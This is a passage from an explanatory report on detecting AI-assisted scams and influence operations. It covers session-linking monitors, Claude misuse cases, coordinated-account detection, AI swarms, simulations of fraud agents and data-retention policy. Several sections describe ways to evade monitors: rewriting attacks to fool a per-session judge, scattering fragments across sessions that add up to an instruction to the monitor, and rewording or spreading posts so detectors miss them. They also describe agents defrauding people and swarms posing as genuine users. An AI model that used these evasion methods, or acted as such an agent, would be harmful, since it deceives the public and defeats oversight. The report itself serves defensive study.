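| Shortlist of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The per-session judge caught every original attack, but it also flagged most of the suspicious-looking harmless histories, so its perfect score is less impressive than it appears. The score also means that the original attacks could be found without linking sessions. The rewritten attacks test linking better, because 12 of them no longer contained any session that the per-session judge would flag.

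Reading everything together recovered only five of those 12. It also missed six attacks that the per-session judge caught, apparently because a few bad sessions looked like minor anomalies among many that seemed authorised. Every scenario fitted comfortably into the amount of text the model can read at once, so lack of space didn't cause the misses. A shortlist helped by removing much of the harmless material.

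These results support *Magnet*'s finding that a small selection of evidence works better than judging sessions one at a time, but they don't show which selection method is best. *Magnet* narrowly beat a compression detector based on Azarafrooz's idea, but that detector kept 20 messages instead of 50 and chose them by resemblance to known schemes instead of by surprise. Choosing by surprise might catch a scheme that no expert has listed. It can also lose evidence that an attacker has made to look ordinary, which is why it missed one rewritten attack.

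The benchmark has few scenarios, all three judges ran on the same model, and the prompts were first drafts. The attacks target companies' own agents, mostly to steal data or gain access, so the benchmark provides little evidence about detecting romance scams or fake newspapers. The rewriting model was used to fool the per-session judge, so an attacker who practised against the shortlist would probably do better.

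Azarafrooz also describes a danger that arises only when a monitor combines sessions. An attacker can scatter pieces of text across sessions that are harmless separately but form an instruction to the monitor when it reads them together. A monitor that reads the full record is more exposed to this than one that reads a shortlist, which may leave out some of the pieces.

### Searching for patterns nobody has listed

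Anthropic's internal tool Clio groups conversations without needing a list of known schemes. According to *Clio* (2024), a language model summarises each conversation, and software then groups the summaries by meaning and labels each group. An analyst can look for unusually large or uniform groups and examine the accounts behind them.

In one such group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but its staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* adds that the accounts had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to escape the normal filters. Such wording helps less against Clio, which compares meaning and can still group differently worded requests for the same thing.

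Anthropic also used Clio to find many accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexual roleplay, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the conversations before Anthropic acted. This review is needed because many people can ask for the same thing without knowing each other. Before the 2024 US election, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed after such searches was general campaigning, which its rules prohibit even when the campaign is open about who is behind it.

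A group has to be fairly large before anyone notices it. The six accounts in the holiday-flat scam would probably disappear among thousands of honest holiday adverts. *Clio* states that the tool is not useful for rare behaviour, however serious, and can't prove that a pattern is absent. The tool also excludes some trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

Hierarchical summarisation addresses the same problem for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer doesn't have to read every click to see that an account has spent all week clicking on adverts. Sumers and colleagues describe it as early research. The main risk is that a summary drops the detail that would have linked two sessions, such as an odd file name that seemed unimportant in both.

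Magnet could catch a single user running a known scheme but would miss a new scheme. Clio can reveal new schemes, but it needs many similar conversations to do so. Both could therefore miss a small campaign that uses a new scheme.

### How the influence operations came to light

Anthropic's September 2026 report explains how the company first noticed each of its nine influence cases. The last column lists some of the evidence that connected the activity or identified the people behind it.

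| Operation | First noticed through | Connecting evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Outside tip, from the research project INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Reused templates and standing instructions |
| GTG-54004, Kenya | Another company's tip, from OpenAI | Batches of 50 tweets, one template for politics and shops |
| GTG-84005, Malaysia | Internal detection | Websites, hosting addresses and code repositories |
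| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Internal detection | Claude's text in published and broadcast material |
| GTG-54002, 70 news sites | Internal investigation | Shared hosting, publication within three minutes |
| GTG-34001, Iran | Internal investigation | Account data, official branding in documents |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | Internal investigation | Fixed batches from one program |
| GTG-84006, MEK | Internal investigation | Same playbook in every workspace |
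| GTG-84002, UAE | Internal investigation | One master file across hundreds of sessions |

"Internal detection" presumably means that an automated system raised an alert, and "internal investigation" that analysts searched for misuse themselves, though an analyst may well start from an alert. If that reading is right, only two of the nine cases began with automated monitoring. Analysts already studying influence operations in the region found the 70 news sites.

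After most of these investigations, Anthropic built detections for the operation's "behavioural signature". It doesn't publish the signatures, but the term suggests a description of how an operation works, regardless of who owns the account. A signature for the Bangladeshi operation might combine its fixed batch sizes with the exact layout of the output, and would still work after the operator opened a new account. It might fail if the operator asked for 12 headlines at a time instead of 15, so a useful signature has to allow some variation, but each variation it allows also makes it match more honest users.

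These reports can't provide a recall figure, because nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed. Finding nine would be a recall of 90% if there were ten in total, but 1% if there were 900. The nine cases also leave out some that Anthropic found, since it chose only the most notable.

Tips could give a rough estimate of recall if companies published more about them. If outside researchers reported 20 operations in a year and a provider had already found 15 of them, its recall would be about 75% for operations that outsiders notice. The September report describes two tips that revealed something new, but not how often Anthropic received tips about operations it already knew about. Operations that outsiders notice are likely to be the most visible ones, so the estimate would be a poor guide to recall for quieter ones.

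### Rotated accounts, resellers and stolen keys

The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A detector that grouped sessions by user ID would have had to start over with each new account, although the operator's program gave all 29 the same fixed batches. Magnet suggests linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens or network addresses, which are harder to replace than an account, but it doesn't test this.

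Resellers offer account rotation to people who can't manage it themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes "hydra cluster" networks, in which a reseller spreads its customers' traffic across many fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The customers in that case were using distillation, which means training other models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The dating-app studio also reached Claude through resellers.

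Reselling also creates false links. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If Magnet treated that account as one user, it could combine one customer's login page with another's email and flag a phishing kit that neither customer had. For the same reason, sharing a pool of accounts is weak evidence that users are connected. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba was using.

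Some people don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic says Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. A scammer among those customers would have appeared in Anthropic's records as part of Moonshot's traffic.

Stolen keys cause a different mistake. The attacker's sessions appear in an honest customer's history, so a link based on payment details would lead to the victim. The best clue in these cases is probably a sudden change in the account's behaviour, such as an accounting firm's key being used at night to write romantic messages.

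Anthropic tries to link reseller accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It looks for irregular activity and account data associated with proxy networks, and it can require users to verify their identity when it suspects reselling. These methods may catch a scammer for using a forbidden reseller without anyone discovering the scam. In the dating case, Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt accounts from such networks.

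### Campaigns spread across companies

Linking every account at one provider still misses work done with other providers' models. The dating studio used models from several companies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an operation probably based in Russia was using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. Each provider in such a campaign sees only part of the scheme, which may never be enough to trigger a flag.

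Matching a model's output to public posts won't reveal all of a campaign, because people write some of the material. Antoniuk reports that employees of the Russian-run research centre in Latin America apparently wrote much of its published material themselves.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic then searched its own records and found the batches of tweets.

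Most of the shared information consists of indicators, which are details that another company can search for, such as web domains, network addresses and social media accounts. For the 70 news sites, Anthropic shared the identifier of the hosting setup, which connects sites with different names and designs. Such an identifier is more useful than a list of domains because it can also reveal sites that weren't on the list.

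Indicators are easy to search for, but a campaign's operators can often replace them quickly. A behavioural signature should last longer, but it is harder to share with other companies, because a social media platform can't search for a batch size that appears only in prompts, and another AI provider may record its sessions differently.

Publishing details of a campaign also shows its operators what to change. In the dating case, Anthropic publicly described how the apps evaded review and listed some of the network's domains and app names, but it gave the store publishers' identities directly to Apple and Google instead of publishing them.

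## Detection where campaigns reach the public

A social media platform sees every account that posts there, whichever company's model wrote the text, though it can't read the prompts behind a campaign. It also sees posts that people wrote themselves, which no AI provider has in its records. Banks see where the money goes, and app stores can compare apps that claim to come from different publishers.

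### Accounts that behave too much alike

Accounts that repeatedly swap usernames with each other may be coordinated, although a single username change is not suspicious. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) reports that six Twitter accounts kept swapping seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraisers and tried to take money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

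The researchers assume that genuine users act fairly independently, so surprising similarity suggests that accounts are working together. An investigator chooses a kind of trace, such as shared links, and connects each account to the traces it left. The investigator then measures how similar each pair of accounts is, discards the pairs with little similarity and looks for clusters among the rest.

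Suppose six accounts post about a local election. All six shared the same national news story, so the investigator ignores it, because a popular link is no evidence of coordination. These are their other links:

| Account | Links shared |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cara | 1, 2, 4 |
| Dev | 5, 6, 7 |
| Ella | 5, 8, 9 |
| Finn | 10, 11, 12 |

A simple measure of similarity is the Jaccard coefficient:

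similarity = links that both accounts shared ÷ links that either account shared

Ana and Ben score 3 ÷ 3, or 1. Cara scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, with each of them. Dev and Ella score 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and the other 11 pairs score 0. A threshold of 0.4 leaves three connections, which join Ana, Ben and Cara into a fully connected cluster. A threshold of 0.6 would drop Cara from the cluster, while 0.1 would create a second cluster of Dev and Ella, who happened to share one story.

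The same steps work for wording, images, reposts and posting times. An investigator can also require accounts to match in two ways, such as posting the same link within the same minute. This reduces false alarms but misses accounts that match in only one way.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the last three months of 2023. They compared whom the accounts retweeted and which hashtags, links, words and images they used. They kept only the top 0.001% of connections by similarity and ignored groups of fewer than six accounts. This left 11 groups with about 540 accounts in total. The largest group mostly amplified accounts associated with Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time.

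In another group, every account had posted the same text urging American lawmakers to press for de-escalation, with a link to a campaign by a Quaker lobbying organisation. The campaign was public, and supporters often paste text that an organisation gives them. But these accounts had written almost nothing else and retweeted heavily, so Elmas and colleagues suspect that someone may have used a network of bots to promote the campaign. The matching text shows that the accounts were coordinated, but not whether real supporters ran them.

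In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish coordinated behaviour, which anyone can measure from public posts, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which depends on fake accounts. A platform has a better chance than outside researchers of telling them apart, because it can also check how people registered and which devices they use.

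Coordination is also a poor sign that a post is false. Elmas and colleagues examined 191 posts that the groups had amplified heavily and found 12 misleading ones, all linked to three groups. A language model screened the posts first and a researcher checked only those it flagged, so the true number may be higher.

### What a swarm would change

These methods work best on campaigns that copy and paste. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2026, warn of campaigns that wouldn't need to. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. Each would probably make detection harder in a different way:

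| Property | Likely effect on detection |
| --- | --- |
| The agents keep lasting identities and memories | Accounts can build up ordinary histories before they are used |
| They pursue shared goals but vary their tone and content | Wording and links overlap less |
| They adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and people's replies | The campaign can drop whatever gets its accounts removed |
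| They need little human oversight | Activity need not follow one team's working hours |
| They can work across platforms | Each platform sees only part of the campaign |

In the election example, a swarm could publish one false story at three addresses and give Ana, Ben and Cara a different link each, which would reduce their similarity scores to zero. The swarm could also spread the posts over a day and write each in a different voice. But the three accounts would still be promoting the same story, and a campaign that never repeated its message would have little chance of persuading anyone. A detector that compares the meaning of posts might therefore find the accounts.

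Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously search live traffic for improbable coordination, with outside audits. They expect operators to respond by training swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements, so they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover rather than to prevent them all.

Fully autonomous swarms were "not yet proven to be widely deployed" as of October 2026, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four levels of automation: people using AI to produce content, people directing a set of synthetic personas, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and agents that also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The commercial service in which Claude chose what more than 100 personas should like and share probably belongs at the second level.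 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations, in which people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts, to come before autonomous swarms.

Some real agents already coordinate on a large scale, though crudely. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of 27,269 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts, matching hours of activity or numbered versions of the same name. The largest operation posted identical text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. The paper treats all 3,734 agents as part of coordinated campaigns, which goes beyond its evidence, since similar names or hours can be a coincidence. Operators also had less reason to hide the connections between their agents than they would elsewhere, because agents on Moltbook had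 no need to pass as human.

### Simulated campaigns

Researchers have used simulations to study agents that imitate ordinary users. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had ten agents promote a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 agents playing ordinary users, half of them sympathetic and half opposed. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times.

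| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Agreed on strategy | Ordinary agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Agents wrote similar posts and reposted much of the same material even when they didn't know who their teammates were, so an operator can't hide a campaign just by keeping its agents unaware of one another. Telling them who their teammates were made them easier to spot, especially by how often they reposted one another.

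Orlando and colleagues did not test a detector, though, and their design probably makes the campaign look more distinctive than a real one would. All ten campaign agents had the same candidate and hashtag to promote, and nobody asked them to hide their connections. The ordinary agents came from two opposing political camps, so their posts were bound to differ more than the campaign's. Averages also don't show how many pairs of ordinary agents would score above a threshold that caught the campaign.

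*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger campaigns, with 1,000 operator agents and 10,000 "civilian" agents on one platform. A manager agent gave the operators private guidance, and the campaign moved through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The researchers ran each of two designs 13 times with the operators and 13 times without. In one design, civilians' trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more with the operators than without them, on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure depends on a formula the researchers chose for how a post changes a civilian's trust, so it doesn't predict the effect on real people.

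The paper reports a "coordinated posting score" of 1.000 in every campaign run. It gives no comparable score for the civilians, who may also have posted about the same things at the same time, so the result doesn't show that the operators were easy to spot. Like the smaller simulation, *IO Factory* tests no detector, but it records every action and which civilians saw each post, so other researchers could use it to test one.

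### Campaigns hidden among real Telegram channels

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on real data mixed with AI-written campaigns. The real data were 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. Most of the channels covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. On a Telegram channel, one publisher posts to many subscribers.

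Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels. Every channel imitated the writing style of a real one, made ten ordinary posts a day as cover and added up to four posts that pushed the campaign's message. The messages were all fictional, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor, and the researchers never posted them to Telegram. They tested 20 kinds of campaign, varying the wording, timing, number of channels and use of links, and generated each kind three times.

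Busy news channels publish many similar posts because they cover the same events, so a plain count of matches would put them at the top of any list of suspects. The detectors for matching text, links and meaning therefore adjust for volume:

strength of connection = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by the first channel × posts by the second)

Suppose two campaign channels publish 196 posts each in two weeks and have 50 matching pairs. Their score is 50 ÷ 196, or about 0.26. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 200 matching pairs score 0.10. A channel's overall suspicion score is the sum of the scores for its five strongest connections.

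| What the detector looks for | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without one | Uninformative |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
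| Similar words within six hours | Reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator using AI can evade the first three detectors with almost no effort by rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link. The detector that compared meaning was much harder to evade. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and can match an English post with its Russian translation. It found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, including those that mixed the two languages.

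The method was less useful than its AUC of up to 0.94 on the quieter campaigns suggests. With 195 real channels, an AUC of 0.94 means that a campaign channel ranks below about 12 innocent ones on average. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average, or fewer if each campaign channel had restated the claim in its own voice.

To catch 80% of that last kind of campaign, the detector had to flag about 17% of the real channels, or roughly 32 real channels for every eight campaign channels it caught. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector based on similar words had a different bias, and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Channels that relay the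 same news agencies or official statements resemble a campaign because they repeat one another.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which language models played 100 of the real channels, and inserted campaigns into it. Every detector failed, and the one that compared meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61, even on a type of campaign it had found perfectly in the real data. The campaign channels published more cover posts in this test, but the researchers attribute the failure mainly to the simulated innocent channels. These were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, because they all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model.

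This helps explain why the campaign agents in the experiment by Orlando and colleagues stood out so much. A campaign is easier to spot when everyone else varies more, and the ordinary agents in the experiment varied a lot. On real platforms, this kind of detection may get harder as more honest people use AI to write or edit their posts.

Some innocent channels in the *TeleTwin* simulation repeated the campaign's claims in their own words. In one test, 15 such channels published 46 of these posts in a week. The detector flagged 11 of those channels, so it was partly detecting the people a campaign had persuaded. *TeleTwin* suggests using signals other than content, such as an account's history and who repeated a claim first. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) likewise proposes looking for changes in an account's behaviour. That approach might have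 caught "Focus Lens News", which returned under a new name after almost ten years of silence.

*TeleTwin* provides the best evidence here on detection, because the innocent channels were real and the researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaigns. But it didn't test detection against a swarm, since the campaigns followed fixed plans and couldn't learn from being caught. The detectors also had only two weeks of posts. A platform that watched a quiet campaign for six months would have far more evidence, but the operator would also have far more evidence about what the platform removes.

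### Banning fraudsters in a simulation

On the simulated platform of *When AI Agents Collude Online*, where a monitor banned suspicious agents, ten malicious agents faced 100 harmless ones and could also send them private messages. The paper measures fraud in two ways:

population rate = harmless agents defrauded ÷ all harmless agents

conversation rate = private conversations that end in fraud ÷ all private conversations between malicious and harmless agents

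The share of the population that is cheated measures the total damage, while the conversation rate, the share of people the fraudsters talk to who are cheated, measures how persuasive they are once they have someone's attention. In a population of 100, a fraudster who talks to two people and cheats one has a conversation rate of 50% but has harmed only 1% of the population.

The researchers compared bans with two other measures. In one, the platform put warning labels on malicious posts and in private chats. In the other, all the harmless agents warned each other about fraud. These are the results when the malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-V3:

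| Measure | Population rate | Conversation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Bans | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Harmless agents warn each other | 2.0% | 12.5% |

Bans probably reduced the share of conversations in which the fraud succeeded by ending chats before the request for money. In another test in the paper, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of conversations after five rounds of messages and 60.2% after 40. The labels reduced the number of victims but didn't make the private chats any safer.

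The population rates vary from run to run. For the same mix of agents with no countermeasures, different parts of the paper report 11%, 12% and 15%. The fall from 15% to 3% is much larger than this variation, so the bans very likely helped. The fall from 10% to 8% when labels were used against Claude 3.7 Sonnet could easily be chance.

The monitor banned no harmless agents, but it only had to distinguish agents instructed to defraud others from agents with no such goal. Real platforms also have charities asking for donations, honest people selling investments and small businesses messaging strangers, and the simulation can't show how many of these a monitor would ban by mistake. Even for users like the simulated ones, zero mistakes among 100 agents is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

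Real fraudsters also spend much of their time behaving normally and can open another account after a ban. Harmless agents may be a poor substitute for human victims. When the researchers replaced the model behind these agents with a stronger one, the population rate fell from 11% to 1% without any bans.

### What banks and app stores can see

In the hypothetical holiday scam, each family's payment looks normal to its own bank. A customer logs in on their usual phone, passes the security checks and sends €400 to a new recipient, as people do when they book a flat. Only the receiving bank can see the deposits add up and the money then leave the account.

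If the operator spreads the deposits over six accounts, the bank can look for links between them much as a social media platform does, using devices, phone numbers and onward payments instead of hashtags. Suppose one phone controls three of the accounts and all six send money to the same cryptocurrency exchange. The shared phone is strong evidence of a link. Many honest customers also use the exchange, so it is weak evidence, like the news story that all six accounts shared in the election example.

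If the six accounts are at six banks, each bank sees only a few payments and needs information from the others.

Payment companies can see fraud that involves no conversation with a victim. The card shop that used Claude Code to check stolen cards produced a stream of attempted checks, which a payment company could look for. The operator spread the checks over several services, but the bank that issued a card could still see all the checks on it.

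Some scams leave very little evidence for banks to detect. On the dating apps where Claude played most of the matches, users made small payments for coins, so their banks would have seen ordinary app purchases and no large transfer to a stranger.

App stores were in a better position to find the dating network. A store can compare apps' code, the servers they contact and the accounts that receive their income to find links between supposedly unrelated publishers. The studio varied its apps' code, but finding a separate company and bank account for each app is harder. Stores also receive complaints and refund requests. Because the studio disguised its apps during review, a store would have to test them again after approval, from devices that look like ordinary customers' phones.

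### Agents that shop for honest customers

Websites have long tried to keep out automated visitors, for example by asking them to solve a puzzle. That made some sense when automated visitors to a checkout page were mostly unwelcome. It makes less sense when an honest customer can ask an agent to compare flats and pay for one:

| | Honest | Fraudulent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person pays | A family books a real flat | A family sends a deposit for a flat that doesn't exist |
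| An agent pays | A family's agent books a real flat | A scammer's agent uses a stolen password and code |

Blocking agents would stop both the booking at the bottom left and the theft at the bottom right. It would not stop the deposit at the top right, which is the typical scam, because the victim is a real person using their own phone.

The two cases in the bottom row may also be indistinguishable by the agents' actions. The phone-scam agent that Fang and colleagues tested made its bank transfer with the victim's password and one-time code. A customer's own agent might use the same details, from an equally unfamiliar computer and at the same speed.

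The bank could more usefully check whether the account holder has authorised this agent to pay this recipient this amount. The customer could set limits on recipients and amounts in advance, and the bank could ask them to confirm any payment outside those limits. This would stop an agent with a stolen password, unless the scammer also persuaded the customer to approve the payment. It wouldn't help a family that believes the advert and tells its own agent to send the deposit.

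## False alarms, privacy and what bans achieve

Nearly everyone a monitor checks is honest, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to scammers or influence operators. A monitor with a recall of 94%, about what the better session monitors reached in tests, flags 94 of them. The number of honest accounts it also flags depends on its false-positive rate:

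| False-positive rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 94 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 94 | about 100 | 48% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, an analyst would have to check more than 1,000 flagged accounts for each malicious one. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare outside benchmarks built to study it. They therefore avoid the F1 score, which changes with how common misuse is.

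The share of malicious accounts, which providers can only guess at, matters as much as the error rate. If 1,000 of the million accounts were malicious, precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be 48% instead of 9%.

The table is also based on one verdict per account, but a monitor that judges every session has many chances to flag the same honest person. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session, someone who runs 200 sessions a month has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. At that rate of use, about 181,000 honest users across the million accounts would be flagged each month. In practice the errors would probably cluster, with a few businesses flagged every week and most people never flagged.

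### Adding a second check

A provider can have a person, or a slower and more expensive model, review what the monitor flags. Suppose the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and flags 1,094 accounts. An analyst spends 20 minutes on each, confirms 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest ones. The review takes about 365 hours and confirms 85 malicious accounts and 20 honest ones, a precision of 81%. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 10%, the analyst would need about 33,000 hours and would wrongly confirm 2,000 honest accounts.

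This calculation is right only if the two checks' errors are independent. The 2% error rate might come from a test on ordinary users, but the analyst sees only users the monitor has flagged. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 honest accounts belong to businesses whose work also looks suspicious to the analyst, who wrongly confirms 150 of them, along with 14 (2%) of the other 700. The confirmed accounts then include 164 honest ones and the 85 malicious ones, so precision falls to 34%.

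Shared mistakes do, however, improve recall. If the analyst would miss ten of the 100 malicious accounts, and those ten include the six that the monitor missed, the two checks together catch 90, compared with about 85 if their mistakes were independent. But false alarms are the larger problem here, and a second check removes more of them if it uses different evidence. Two language models reading the same trace may both mistake an advertising agency for a troll farm, while a person who telephones the agency's clients is less likely to make that mistake.

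### Lawful users who look alike

Several kinds of honest business do work that resembles a documented scam or influence operation:

| Lawful user | What the monitor sees | Similar misuse | Evidence that could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing agency | Batches of posts for many accounts | The Kenyan tweet operation | Clients' approval, labels on paid posts |
| Companion app | Characters that never admit to being AI | The dating network | What the app tells its customers |
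| Customer service | Scripted replies to strangers, requests for payment | The fake law firms | Whether the company exists and receives the money |
| Newsroom | Rewritten articles in fixed formats | The 70 fake news sites | Real reporters and a named owner |
| Security tester | Phishing emails and copied login pages | A phishing kit | Permission from the organisation under test |

Reading the text more closely would not settle all of these cases. The Kenyan operator used the same template for a minister and for shops, so nobody could tell the political work from the retail work by the form of the request. In the dating case, anyone who compared the studio's adverts with its instructions to Claude could have seen the deception in a few minutes.

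Past rewards can mislead a provider that asks a security tester for proof of legitimate work. Testers might show payments from HackerOne, a service through which companies reward people who report security flaws. But Anthropic found a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected such rewards from them, of $2,000 and $5,000. Permission for a particular test is better evidence, especially if the provider confirms it with the target using contact details the provider found itself.

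Confirming who someone is doesn't establish what they are doing. The Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform was a real technology firm, and the platform posed as a tool for defending against disinformation. The journalists who used Claude for Russian state media worked for real newsrooms. In both cases, the best evidence was in the work itself, such as an instruction to remove warnings that claims were unverified.

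Criminals can also fake or steal an identity. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator, GTG-50020, who automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces. In another scheme, victims completed a genuine identity check through a lookalike website, which captured the verified session for the operator to use.

When an AI key is stolen, the account holder is not the person misusing it. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen AI keys, rotating them so that the activity blended in with their owners' traffic. Banning a key owner's account would punish the victim, so the provider needs to cancel the key and tell the owner.

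Payment records can be strong evidence of fraud, but a model provider usually sees only how the customer pays for the model. The provider would need a bank's help to find out whether a supposed charity's donations go to a private account.

### The dispute over stored conversations

To link sessions over several weeks, a provider has to keep some record of them. Many businesses don't want that, and some buy zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that make it difficult to let a provider keep their data.

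Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days since 9 June 2026, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

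Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule, particularly if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't, and in August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and the customer receives the full alert.

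Anthropic then announced a similar system, which according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* will let businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Some businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention until the system is ready. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

The two systems differ in who acts on a flag. Anthropic's sends flags to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to staff the alert queue. Sending flags to the customer makes sense for a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it would achieve nothing if the customer were running the scam. In that case, OpenAI would still learn that something was wrong and could respond,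 but it would have to act without reading the conversation.

Neither system was designed mainly to detect fraud. Anthropic says its system looks for things such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention to ordinary subscribers, so a scammer with a personal ChatGPT account gains nothing from it. A scammer might benefit from using another company's chatbot if that company has bought zero retention. OpenAI makes such companies responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

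These are some of the current retention rules:

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's developer service, default | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or answers, except images that may show child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI, "Safety Retention" | Flagged content, which staff may read; OpenAI can impose this on a zero-retention customer to investigate severe risks |
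| Anthropic, most capable models for businesses | Prompts and answers for 30 days, with exceptions for some organisations |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Content for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven |

OpenAI gives customers written notice before imposing Safety Retention. The notice protects honest customers but also warns dishonest ones. Anthropic applies its two-year and seven-year limits to chats that its automated systems flag as breaking the rules, so a false alarm can make it keep an honest person's conversation for longer. In the example with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the provider could hold flagged chats from about 1,000 honest accounts along with those from 94 malicious ones.

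A 30-day window would cover the two weeks of activity that Anthropic examined on the dating network, but not an operator who creates personas in June and first uses them in September, unless an earlier chat had triggered a flag.

### The case for keeping less

Civil-liberties groups object that once chats are stored, other people will want to read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) argues that police need a warrant to obtain chat logs and that companies should minimise the data available. It also wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many demands they receive.

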